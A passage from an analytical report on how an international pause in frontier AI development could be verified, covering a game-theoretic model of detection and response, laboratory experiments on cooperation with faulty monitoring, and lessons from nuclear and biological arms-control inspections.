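Responding to a violation without racing would matter most if racing were as dangerous as the AI Futures Project believes. Gan's baseline payoffs use milder risks than the scenario he calibrates to, in which the simulated chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race from the start and 2.3% if both keep to the pause for 36 months. With those figures, a leader that discovered a violation would rather keep waiting than race. The follower knows this, so the threat of racing does not deter it, however good the monitoring is.

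Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. The pause can then hold until month 10.4, when the shrinking window ends it. Something other than deterrence would have to sustain the agreement for its first six months.

A much lower risk does not help either. Gan repeats the analysis with a 25% chance of catastrophe if one country develops at full speed and 28% if both do. The threat to race is then credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from pausing that, at the baseline cost, they stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would last until month 5.3. Both governments must find racing dangerous enough to pay for a pause, but not so dangerous that they would never carry out the threat.

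The benefit of a completed pause is uncertain. The 2.3% figure assumes that the first country to finish development ends the danger from the other, for instance by defending against it. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause with no violations leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 7% with it.

### What the game leaves out

Gan notes that the model leaves out false findings, private monitoring and repeated renewals of the agreement. He expects renewals to help restraint hold, because the prospect of future cooperation gives each side more to lose. He expects false or private findings to make restraint harder to sustain.

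The effect of false findings can be estimated within his game. Suppose each review carries a 10% chance that a false finding starts a race although both countries complied. Compliance is then worth less, so the required chance of detection rises from 32% to 39%, and the countries will pay for at most 0.050 findings a month instead of 0.056. These changes raise the critical window from 6.89 to 9.8 months, and the pause ends at about month 8 instead of 18.9. With a 17% chance of a false finding, the pause could not begin (own arithmetic). False alarms made little difference to the required accuracy in the single-violation threshold, but here they also reduce what the countries will spend to achieve it.

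Gan's model counts only the money or resources spent on monitoring. It leaves out the harm from any military secrets that inspections expose, though Gan cites Coe and Vaynman on this problem. Doubling the monitoring cost is enough to rule out the baseline agreement, so a security loss as large as that cost would also rule it out.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as inputs, and he describes the resulting dates as conditional boundaries, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks has a firmer basis, because it follows from growing computing power whenever the follower can use that power, and it held in every variant he tried that started with a positive window.

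### Other models with a chance of detection

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models many development teams in a race for AI supremacy to study whether safe behaviour spreads among them. In its evolutionary model, strategies that earn more become more common, as if teams copied successful rivals. The paper separates the conditions under which safety is best for everyone from those under which evolution selects it. It also examines a risk of being found out that has longer-lasting repercussions.

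Restraint must meet a stricter condition to spread by imitation than to be an equilibrium. A common test is whether restraint earns more on average than violation when half of the others restrain and half violate. In Gan's baseline, this raises the required chance of detection from 32% to 42%, because the gains from restraint must also make up for a country's losses against violators (own arithmetic). This test suits an industry with many companies better than it suits two governments, which can negotiate and need not learn by copying each other.

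Companies also differ from governments because a regulator can fine them. Let a company gain M from belonging to a licensing scheme and following its rules, and G more from secretly breaking them. A violation leads to a fine P with probability q, and a company that followed the rules is fined by mistake with probability f. The fine deters if (q − f)P ≥ G. The company joins only if M ≥ fP, since otherwise the expected cost of mistaken fines outweighs the benefits of membership. Some fine meets both conditions only if

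**q ≥ f(1 + G/M).**

If G is twice M, detection must be at least three times as likely as a mistaken fine. If there are no mistaken fines, any chance of detection is enough as long as the fine is large enough (own arithmetic). The discount factor drops out because the penalty is a fine, not the loss of future cooperation. Between rival powers, the nearest substitute for a fine is a concession by the accused side.

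*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concerns AI chips with built-in ways to prove or enforce compliance. It uses a simple model to rank agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. The paper judges agreements based on verification likely to be the more stable kind, even though they may at first look easier to abandon suddenly, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. This assumes that the agreement addresses the risks that motivated it. In terms of the thresholds, the hardware would lower B, which reduces g and therefore the monitoring accuracy needed.

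In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China, by analogy with the game theory of early nuclear strategy.

No one has yet combined Gan's game with the repeated RAND model of Abraham and colleagues. Gan's game includes a chance of detection, but countries go through only one review, and its findings are always true. In the RAND model, countries interact repeatedly, but they always see what the other did. Neither is a repeated game with noisy monitoring of the kind Green and Porter solved for cartels. Solving one for AI would show whether the value of future renewals outweighs the damage from false findings. For now, there is only Gan's expectation that these two effects work in opposite directions.

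## Laboratory evidence on cooperation with faulty monitoring

When the threshold is met, restraint could be an equilibrium, and economists have tested in the laboratory whether people then choose it. In a typical experiment, students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money against an anonymous partner. After each round, a computer ends the game with a fixed, known probability, so the chance of another round serves as δ. When a game ends, each student starts another with a new partner. Cooperating corresponds to restraint, and defecting to a violation.

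### Why the equilibrium condition is not enough

The standard survey of these experiments is *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018). The 2016 manuscript pools 15 papers with perfect monitoring, covering 2,415 subjects and about 157,000 choices. Cooperation is more common where it can be an equilibrium, but that alone does not lead most subjects to cooperate. Rates are high only when cooperating remains a good choice for someone quite unsure what the partner will do. In their earlier experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), cooperation fell to low levels as subjects gained experience in games where it could not be an equilibrium.

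Experimenters often measure this robustness by risk dominance. Complying is risk-dominant if it is the better choice for a side that thinks its rival as likely to violate as to comply. Take perfect monitoring first. Against a rival that follows the permanent trigger, a side that does the same gets W/(1 − δ), and against a permanent violator it gets S + δN/(1 − δ). A side that always violates gets B + δN/(1 − δ) and N/(1 − δ) against the same two rivals. With equal weight on each rival, the trigger is at least as good if

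δ ≥ 1 − (W − N)/(B − S).

In the example with W = 2, B = 3, N = 0 and S = −1, the required δ rises from one third to one half (my calculation).

The monitoring version for a decisive violation follows the same steps. A side that complies gets W if its rival complies. If the rival violates, the complying side gets N after a timely alarm and S otherwise, or qN + (1 − q)S on average. A side that violates gets qN + (1 − q)B against a complying rival and N against another violator. With equal weights, complying is at least as good if W + (1 − q)S ≥ (1 − q)B + N, which gives

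**q ≥ 1 − (W − N)/(B − S).**

The equilibrium threshold, g/(1 + g), is the same formula with N in place of S. The stricter threshold therefore adds the harm to a side that restrains while its rival secretly advances. The equilibrium calculation leaves out this harm because it assumes each side expects the other to comply.

With Gan's baseline payoffs of 2.5, 3.2, 1.0 and 0.6, the stricter threshold is 1 − 1.5/2.6, or 42% instead of 32%, the same rise as in the test for restraint spreading by imitation. The two countries would still pay for that much monitoring at the start, but they would refuse once the response window fell below 9.9 months, instead of 6.9. The pause would last about seven months instead of 19 (own arithmetic).

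With these payoffs, when q is 35%, just above the equilibrium threshold, a side should comply only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will. The required confidence falls to 21% when q is 60% and to 3% when q is 90% (own arithmetic).

The period-by-period threshold changes in a similar way. With l = (N − S)/(W − N), the single-alarm condition becomes

q ≥ f + (g + l)[1 − δ(1 − f)]/δ,

which is the earlier formula with g + l in place of g. For δ = 0.9, f = 0.05 and g = 1, an l of 1 raises the required q from 0.21 to 0.37 (own arithmetic).

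Risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation either. According to *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cooperation sometimes failed to rise with experience even where it was both an equilibrium and risk-dominant.

### A dilemma with random errors

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports an experiment in which 384 subjects at Harvard played games with a 7/8 chance of another round. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the intended one. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points across treatments. Thirty points were worth a dollar, and subjects earned $22 on average for about 90 minutes, including a $10 show-up fee.

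These treatments allow a direct check of the single-alarm threshold. An alarm is any round in which at least one move appears as a defection. Alarms occur in 89% of rounds when one player intends to defect and in 23% when both intend to cooperate. The table compares this q of 0.89 with the q each condition requires.

| Points a cooperator gives the partner | g | Required q, equilibrium | Required q, risk dominance | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, all rounds |
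|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.99 | none suffices | 54% | 32% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 75% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 79% | 61% |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 76% | 59% |

(The required values are own arithmetic for the permanent trigger. The cooperation rates, from the last four games of each session, are those of Fudenberg and colleagues.)

Cooperation was lowest in the first treatment, where permanent defection is the only equilibrium. It was 17 percentage points higher when the equilibrium condition held, and another 12 points higher, a marginally significant difference, when risk dominance held too. Fudenberg and colleagues, who measured risk dominance with tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move), conclude that it has "at best limited predictive power" in noisy games. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *It's Payback Time*. They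 reanalyse the same data using a strategy that is similar to tit-for-tat but can be an equilibrium, and find that risk dominance then explains the pattern. Four treatments are too few to settle the disagreement, but they clearly support the equilibrium threshold as a minimum.

In the last treatment, q was far above both requirements, yet subjects still defected in about two of every five rounds. Errors account for part of this. With the same rewards, cooperation was 59% at an error rate of 1/8, 82% at 1/16, and 78% with no errors. The difference between the last two could be chance. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, records one successful replication of the study, from 2016.

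### Slow to punish

In most of the models above, a single alarm starts a race, but few of the Harvard subjects behaved that way. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, players who had been cooperating continued to do so after their partner's first defection in 63% to 67% of cases, compared with 42% in the control without errors. Many wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt and defected only after two or three bad rounds.

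Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the share of subjects who followed each of 20 strategies. When cooperating gave the partner 8 points, about 63% used a lenient strategy, which doesn't punish the first defection. The most common of these, at 20%, was tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row and cooperates again as soon as the partner does. Only 4% followed the permanent trigger, while 23% always defected. Subjects were less willing to forgive than to delay punishment. Once cooperative players had started to punish, they returned to cooperation in 18% of the following rounds when cooperating gave 4 points, and in about a third when it gave 5 or 8.

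Leniency increased earnings in simulations by Fudenberg and colleagues, which matched each strategy against the mix that subjects actually played. In the 8-point treatment, tit-for-two-tats earned 29.7 points, the permanent trigger 24.0 and permanent defection 21.0. When both players mean to cooperate, false alarms occur in 23% of rounds, so a permanent trigger would end cooperation after about four rounds, in games that lasted eight on average. Waiting for two bad moves in a row is a simple way to pool evidence. The probability of seeing two defections in a row is 1/64 if the player meant to cooperate both times and 49/64 if the player meant to defect both times, so the ratio of true to false alarms rises from 7 to 49 (own arithmetic).

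Players can exploit tit-for-two-tats by defecting every other round, which rarely triggers the punishment, so the rule was not an equilibrium in any treatment. Few subjects tried to exploit it. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that the best exploitative strategy would have earned 0.2% to 5.3% more than the best cooperative one, perhaps too small a gain for subjects to discover in an hour and a half. A government with a staff of analysts and much more at stake would be more likely to discover it.

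Leniency also delays the response. Suppose the leader in Gan's baseline waited for a second finding before restarting. At the monitoring rate just high enough to deter cheating, the chance of two findings within the 12-month window is 6%, compared with 32% for one. Getting back to 32% would take three times as many findings a month, which is more than the two countries would pay for (own arithmetic). Findings in Gan's model are always true, so the leader has no reason to wait. If the detector sometimes erred, governments would probably want a second finding, and models that assume an immediate response would then understate how good monitoring has to be.

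### Public and private signals

In theory, restraint is harder to sustain when findings are private. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) tested this on 206 subjects at New York University, using the same game with three kinds of monitoring. Under perfect monitoring, each player saw the partner's choice. Under public monitoring, both players saw the same two signals, one about each player's choice, and each signal was wrong 10% of the time. Under private monitoring, each player saw only the signal about the partner. The chance of another round was 90%, and the average payoffs were W = 42.2, B = 50.2, N = 19.8 and S = 11.8, so g and l were both 0.36.

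| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation, all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and then seeing one bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Share using lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Share who always defected | 31% | 19% | 27% |

(Figures from the 2015 working paper. Cooperation rates in the first two rows are for the last four games.)

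The cooperation rate under private monitoring matched the rate under perfect monitoring, and its gap to the rate under public monitoring was not statistically significant. In the public treatment, a permanent trigger set off by either signal would need a q of at least 0.30 to be an equilibrium and 0.41 to be risk-dominant, and the actual q was 0.91 (own arithmetic). As at Harvard, roughly 40% of choices were uncooperative although q was well above both thresholds.

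Aoyagi and colleagues calculate that two players who defected permanently after the first bad signal would get only 37% of the gain from unbroken cooperation. Subjects used more patient rules. Under private monitoring, about a fifth kept what amounts to a running count, which rises with each good signal and falls with each bad one, and defected when it dropped below zero. This resembles a sequential test, except that the count cannot rise above two, so a long good record gives a player little room to cheat. The version Aoyagi and colleagues published in 2019 likewise concludes that such changes in strategy reduce the damage from noise.

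Cooperation was higher with public noise than without noise, but this is no reason to prefer noisy monitoring. In an earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette, cooperation declined steadily as a public signal became noisier. Matsushima and Toyama found that subjects with private signals cooperated more, and reacted more strongly to each signal, when the signals were more accurate.

Subjects in the private treatment also had more information than two governments would. After each game, the computer showed both players everything that either had done and seen, so they could learn how often a bad signal had been false. A government may never find out whether its suspicion was right, and may go on believing that its rival cheated.

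### When a finding proves the violation

Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether conclusive evidence of defection helps sustain cooperation. Their 136 subjects in Konstanz saw public signals that were wrong 20% of the time. The chance of another round was 80%, and g and l were both 0.8. In one treatment, the two signals always matched when the players had made the same choice, so a mismatch proved that one of them had defected. In the other, the two errors were independent, so the signals were never conclusive. Before each game, partners could chat for two minutes.

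A mismatch is an alarm with a false-alarm probability f of 0 and a detection probability q of 0.68. With f at 0, a permanent trigger needs a q of only 0.2 to be an equilibrium and 0.4 to be risk-dominant. With independent signals, where any bad signal counts as an alarm, f is 0.36 and q is 0.84, just short of the 0.85 needed for an equilibrium (own arithmetic). The theory therefore predicts more cooperation when the evidence is conclusive.

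Subjects cooperated in 78% of rounds with conclusive evidence and 79% without it. Those with conclusive evidence understood it. An estimated 56% based their behaviour on whether the signals matched, and most of these switched to permanent defection at the first mismatch. Some partners defected, so punishments were frequent, and cooperation fell by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds, compared with 9 points when the evidence was ambiguous. With ambiguous evidence, an estimated 76% of subjects simply kept cooperating. When a cooperating player saw a good signal about itself and a bad one about its partner, it cooperated again in 79% of cases with ambiguous evidence and 33% with conclusive evidence.

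This result casts doubt on the idea that better verification makes an agreement last longer. Better evidence makes cheating riskier, but it also removes the other side's excuse for overlooking an incident. Proof helps only if violations become rare enough to make up for the harsher responses, and they did not in short games played by students. Agreeing in advance on a limited response to a proven violation might avoid some of the damage.

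The 79% is the more surprising figure, since neither condition was met. The chat may explain it, as nearly all pairs used it to coordinate, mostly on mutual cooperation, and hardly any discussed what would happen if the signals differed. Bao and colleagues also note that the treatment fell only just short of the equilibrium threshold. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives a separate critical discount factor for players who can talk first, and reports that it helps to predict cooperation in the laboratory. Governments negotiate for months before they sign an agreement, so the stricter detection requirement may be too pessimistic for them. On the other hand, a would-be violator loses nothing by talking, and a student who breaks a promise to a stranger in the laboratory has only a few cents at stake.

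### From students to governments

Players in these experiments knew the payoffs, the error rates and the chance of another round, which were the same for both sides. Governments considering an AI pause would know none of these, and each would have to guess what the other believed about them. The students decided quickly, in 1.3 seconds on average at Harvard, and played for a few dollars. Neither side could win the contest outright with one undetected violation, so the results bear on the period-by-period thresholds but not on the threshold for a decisive violation.

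A cooperation rate of 59% describes many pairs of strangers, about a fifth of whom defected whatever happened, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that one particular agreement survives. Some of the results probably do apply to governments. Fudenberg and colleagues found that leniency was unrelated to how much subjects gave away in a separate sharing game, and they attribute it to strategy rather than kindness. Governments have the same strategic reason to tolerate a first alarm that may be false. They also face the same problem as the permanent defectors, who did badly but rarely tried cooperating and so had little chance to learn that it worked better.

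The largest difference between laboratory subjects and governments may be practice. For payoffs with g and l both at 0.5, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in a subject's first game. By the fifteenth game, the same change raises it from 20% to 81%. Subjects thus respond weakly to the models' incentives at first, and strongly only after many games with new partners. The United States and China have long dealt with each other, but a pause in frontier AI would be their first game of this kind.

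## What arms control inspectors aimed for and what they caught

A pause in frontier AI would be new to the United States and China, but governments have spent decades checking limits on nuclear, biological and missile programmes. Their inspectors had to decide how accurate monitoring needed to be. The violations that later came to light show roughly how long detection and response took.

### The numbers nuclear inspectors use

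The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civilian plants into bombs. Its goal in the treaty language is "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities". In an account from the early 1980s, the IAEA explained how it turned these words into an amount, a time, a detection probability q and a false-alarm probability f.

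The amount, called a significant quantity, is roughly what a state would need to make one explosive device, including losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs further processing. The time depends on how quickly a state could turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming that it had already built the necessary plants and tested everything else. This conversion time is close to the response window in the models.

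| Diverted material | Conversion time | Detection goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | one month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| Either of them in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | one year |

(Figures from the 2001 safeguards glossary of the IAEA. The goals applied to states where the agency had not yet ruled out secret nuclear activities.)

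In the early 1980s the agency aimed for a detection probability of 90–95% and a false-alarm probability below 5%. By 2001 it planned its measurements around two detection probabilities, a "high" one of 90% and a "low" one of 20%. It used the 5% figure only to decide how many samples to take. Inspectors followed up every anomaly before accusing anyone, so the agency estimated that the real false-alarm rate was far lower.

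When f is near zero, deterring a decisive violation requires q ≥ g/(1 + g). A q of 90% is therefore enough for a temptation ratio g of up to 9, a q of 95% for a g of up to 19, and a q of 20% only for a g of up to 0.25 (own arithmetic).

The goals did not come from such a calculation. The IAEA wrote that they "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that policy had to play a part. An advisory group of technical experts proposed the values in 1977, and the agency adopted them provisionally as guidelines for planning inspections.

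The American contribution was even less formal. In October 1977 the State Department sent its embassies a cable proposing criteria of 8 kg of plutonium, a detection probability of 95–99% and a false-alarm probability of 1–5%. Four months later Shea and Smith, senior officials at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told the commission in *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (1978) that "no formal study or analyses had been conducted" to arrive at the criteria. The commission's staff objected that some combinations of q and f might be virtually impossible to achieve, and feared that governments would read the amounts as quantities a state could safely steal.

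### What the goals left open

The goal was to detect a diversion of metal within a month, although the conversion time was 7–10 days. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, called this puzzling. If inspectors come once a month at a time the violator can't predict, the chance that they come within ten days of a diversion is one in three. A nominal q of 90% then falls to 30% within the response window, which deters only if g is below about 0.43, instead of 9 (own arithmetic). Cochran added that both periods were far too short for diplomacy, since ten days would not even be enough for the agency's staff to write a report and its board to pass it to the UN Security Council.

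In their cable, American officials had asked for surveillance that could detect a removal of such material within a week. The agency aimed to detect a removal within two to three weeks in the early 1980s and within a month by 2001, while the conversion time stayed at 7–10 days. A plant must be shut down and cleaned out before inspectors can take a full inventory, and most operators would accept this once or twice a year at most. The goal therefore moved towards what operators would tolerate.

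Cochran also thought the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too large. A test designed to detect large diversions often misses small ones. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, a test with a 5% false-alarm probability that catches a missing 8 kg 90% of the time catches a missing 1 kg only 10% of the time (own arithmetic).

Large plants were a problem even at 8 kg. The agency put measurement uncertainty at about 1% of the material in a plant. Used fuel from a power reactor is about 1% plutonium, so a plant that reprocesses 100 tonnes of it a year handles about a tonne of plutonium, with an uncertainty of about 10 kg (own arithmetic). The commission's staff said the American target might be unachievable at plants that reprocess more than 100 tonnes a year.

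Inspectors sometimes fell short of their goals even at plants that had declared all their material. In 2000, they fully met the quantity goal at 88% of 276 facilities holding plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar material, and partly met it at another 7%, according to FDD (2017), a US think tank.

The IAEA has since moved away from one standard for all states. Its 2022 glossary describes targets that the agency sets for each state after working out how that state could obtain material for a bomb. The agency calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" but expects it to increase with the agency's detection capabilities. Forty years earlier, it had made the related point that it can raise or lower its own q but cannot know what risk a government believes it is running, and deterrence in the models depends on that belief.

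### The American standard

For treaties with the Soviet Union, American officials used a verification standard that specified no probability of detection. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was "effective" if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit.

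The standard closely matches the threshold for a decisive violation. Detection counts only within the response window, and the response must remove the violator's gain, so the share the violator keeps (a in the earlier notation) must be close to zero. The standard covers only "militarily significant" violations, meaning those with a large B. When g is 0.1, a q of 9% is enough (own arithmetic), so a system can reasonably miss most small violations.

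Someone has to decide which violations are significant. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), Cold War officials learned to separate cheating that threatened American security from cheating that only showed Soviet leaders to be untruthful. This distinction makes it easy to leave violations unanswered, because each one can look minor by itself. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, complained that the debate over Soviet violations was full of quibbles over technical and legal trivia and ignored the state of the American military after two decades of arms control.

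### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Inspections also created opportunities for espionage.

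Science could not settle how many inspections were enough, because that depended on what a secret test series was worth to the other government. Suppose that instruments record 50 ambiguous tremors a year, including the five secret tests a violator needs, and that inspectors pick sites at random and always recognise a test. Three inspections then have a 28% chance of catching at least one test, and seven have a 55% chance. One test series would not have won the Cold War, so the period-by-period threshold applies. At δ = 0.9 and without false alarms, three inspections deter if g is below about 2.5, and seven if it is below about 4.9 (own arithmetic). The Soviet offer of three was therefore enough if g was 2, but if g was 4, the American number of seven was needed.

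Better instruments could have made the dispute matter less by reducing the number of ambiguous tremors. With 20 ambiguous tremors instead of 50, three inspections would have a 60% chance of catching at least one of the five tests, which is better than the chance with seven inspections among 50 (own arithmetic).

But the number of ambiguous tremors was disputed. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, recounts how opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard the trick would be and what would happen to a state caught trying it.

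The two governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed later in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which required inspections.

### Four violations and their delays

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: those against the spread of weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest monitoring system for each kind had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Earlier and weaker systems did fail, most seriously when the IAEA concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Every weapons programme it missed was still discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

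The table gives the timing of four well-documented violations, including one of a biological weapons treaty.

| Violation | Began | First official suspicion | Public accusation or finding | Remedy or withdrawal | Years from start to suspicion | Years from suspicion to remedy or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1980 | 1984 | 1992 | 5 | 12 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1979 | 1983 | 1984 | 1989 | 4 | 6 |
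| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1990 | 1991 | 1991 | 8 | 1 |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | 2008 | 2013 | 2014 | 2019 | 5 | 6 |

(The years are those commonly given, and the beginnings of secret programmes are approximate. The last two columns are own arithmetic.)

**Soviet biological weapons.** The Soviet Union kept working on biological weapons after the treaty banning them took effect in 1975. The treaty had no inspectors. In 1980 the United States publicly asked about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and in 1984 it formally accused Moscow of running an offensive programme. Strong evidence came only in 1989, when a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain. Britain and the United States protested in private in 1990. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Concerns remained, and the three governments set up a special process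 to bring Russia into full compliance, as Roberts describes.

The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Although the building was enormous, American satellites did not identify it until 1983, about four years after construction began. Moscow claimed that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar and admitted the violation. The radar never went into operation, so the Soviet Union gained nothing from the violation, which is the result the American standard requires.

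After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret programme to enrich uranium. Around the same time, the IAEA wrote that nobody had established or seriously alleged a breach of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Throughout the 1980s its inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites, including a research centre where some of the secret work took place. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the safeguards system "largely missed" the programme until 1991. Inspectors uncovered it that year because the UN gave them much wider access after Iraq lost the war over Kuwait.

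**The 9M729 missile.** A 1987 treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. According to the United States, Russia first flew the 9M729 in 2008 and disguised its range by splitting the tests between a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and a mobile one. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so the evidence came from national intelligence. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and made it public in 2014. NATO's members jointly endorsed the charge only in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Russia has always denied the violation.

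The IAEA's 90% detection goal did not help in Iraq because it applied only to declared material. The agency had reasoned that if secretly diverting this material carried a high risk of detection, a state that wanted a bomb would choose another route, such as building secret plants. Iraq built secret plants. In a threshold, q therefore has to be the detection probability on the route that suits the violator best, which may be one that inspectors never visit.

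### Why the list misleads

The table omits violations that nobody has found, so it makes detection look faster and more reliable than it was. Suppose that each secret programme has a 10% chance a year of being discovered, so that discovery takes ten years on average. After 20 years, about one programme in seven is still hidden. The others took an average of 6.9 years to find, so an observer who knew only of those would underestimate the average delay by almost a third (own arithmetic). Baker's "zero known major failures" also excludes any failures that nobody has found.

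The list also leaves out violations that monitoring deterred, so we can't use it to estimate how many governments decided not to try. It provides little evidence of how often monitoring catches an attempt.

False alarms are missing as well. In the 1980s the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its allies were using "yellow rain" toxins in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts reports that many allies concluded from the episode that the United States could not keep its evidence straight. He adds that such doubts also suit governments that would rather dispute the evidence than join in punishing anyone. A finding that others don't accept is not public in the sense the models require.

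Two of the four discoveries depended on a defector or a lost war, and no agreement can rely on either. The discoveries in Iraq led the IAEA to seek wider powers, and from 1997 states could accept a protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared sites. But Allison and Herzog observe that each major improvement in detection followed a crisis. If one violation could decide the contest, there may be no chance to improve the system after its first failure.

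### After detection

The American strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, written for RAND, that the risk of detection does not deter a violator unless the violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains. In January 1961 he published an essay whose title asked what should happen after detection. Roberts summarises the essay's reasons for expecting weak consequences. The world public forgets quickly, and the injured country may value its long-term policies more than punishing one violation. A violator can also exploit the weaknesses of international organisations, and economic sanctions work better on cautious governments than on reckless ones.

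Iklé distinguished military measures that restore the situation before the agreement from measures that go further and punish. He expected the restorative kind to deter poorly, and described the cheat's view of it as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In most of the models, however, an alarm triggers a race, which is a restorative measure, and the threat of a race still deters cheating because the violator loses W − N.

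The disagreement comes down to how much the violator values the agreement. Iklé's violator gains nothing from mutual restraint, so W equals N. If the response is purely restorative, compliance requires a q of 100%. Adding a penalty as large as the prize, B − N, lowers the required q to 50%, and a penalty nine times as large lowers it to 10% (own arithmetic). Iklé was right about a government that signs an agreement intending to cheat, but a government that signs because it fears the race is already punished when the race resumes.

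His warning about the will to respond fits the record better. In three of the four cases, the delay from first suspicion to remedy or withdrawal was longer than the delay from the start of the violation to first suspicion. Counted from the public accusation instead, the two delays are about equal. Counting from first suspicion probably understates the imbalance, because intelligence agencies often suspect a violation before their governments say so. Some of the waiting was reasonable. Before 1989 the evidence on Soviet biological weapons was weak, and governments, like the subjects in the Harvard experiment, had reason to doubt a first alarm. But the United States waited five years after its public accusation over the 9M729 missile, and in 1990 London and Washington kept their protest quiet partly to avoid weakening the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Iraq is the exception because the means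 of enforcement were in place before the finding.

Repeated-game models usually assume that the race begins as soon as the alarm sounds. Suppose instead that it begins T years after the violation does, whether detection or hesitation caused the delay. Without false alarms, the limit on delay that applied to the sequential test then applies to the whole of T, and the threat deters only if

**T ≤ ln(1 + 1/g)/r.**

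At r = 0.1, the limit is 11 years for g = 0.5 and about seven years for g = 1, compared with the 1.8 years found earlier for g = 5. The shortest total delay in the table is Iraq's, at nine years. A race that started that late would deter cheating only if g were below about 0.7 (own arithmetic).

Better detectors can only partly make up for slow governments. At g = 1 and r = 0.1, if the response is immediate, the detection system has to raise an alarm once every ten years of violation on average. If the response comes five years after the alarm, the system has to raise one about every two years. At g = 5, no detector can make up for a five-year delay (own arithmetic). Where a violation is decisive, the response window in Gan's model of a pause starts at 12 months, and a dispute as long as the one over the 9M729 missile would last several times longer than that.

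A trigger strategy also assumes that both sides know the response in advance. The IAEA noted that states are very reluctant to specify the sanctions they would impose for a breach. Its board can suspend assistance, ask for the return of material and report the breach to the Security Council. But the agency expected the reactions of individual states to matter most, and it could not say what those would be.

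## What could be detected in AI development today

Nuclear inspectors know which materials a bomb needs, and most proposed AI agreements treat computing power as the nearest equivalent to those materials, because frontier models have needed thousands of specialised chips and inspectors can count chips. The detection probability q and the detection rate μ then depend on how well inspectors can account for those chips and determine what they are being used for.

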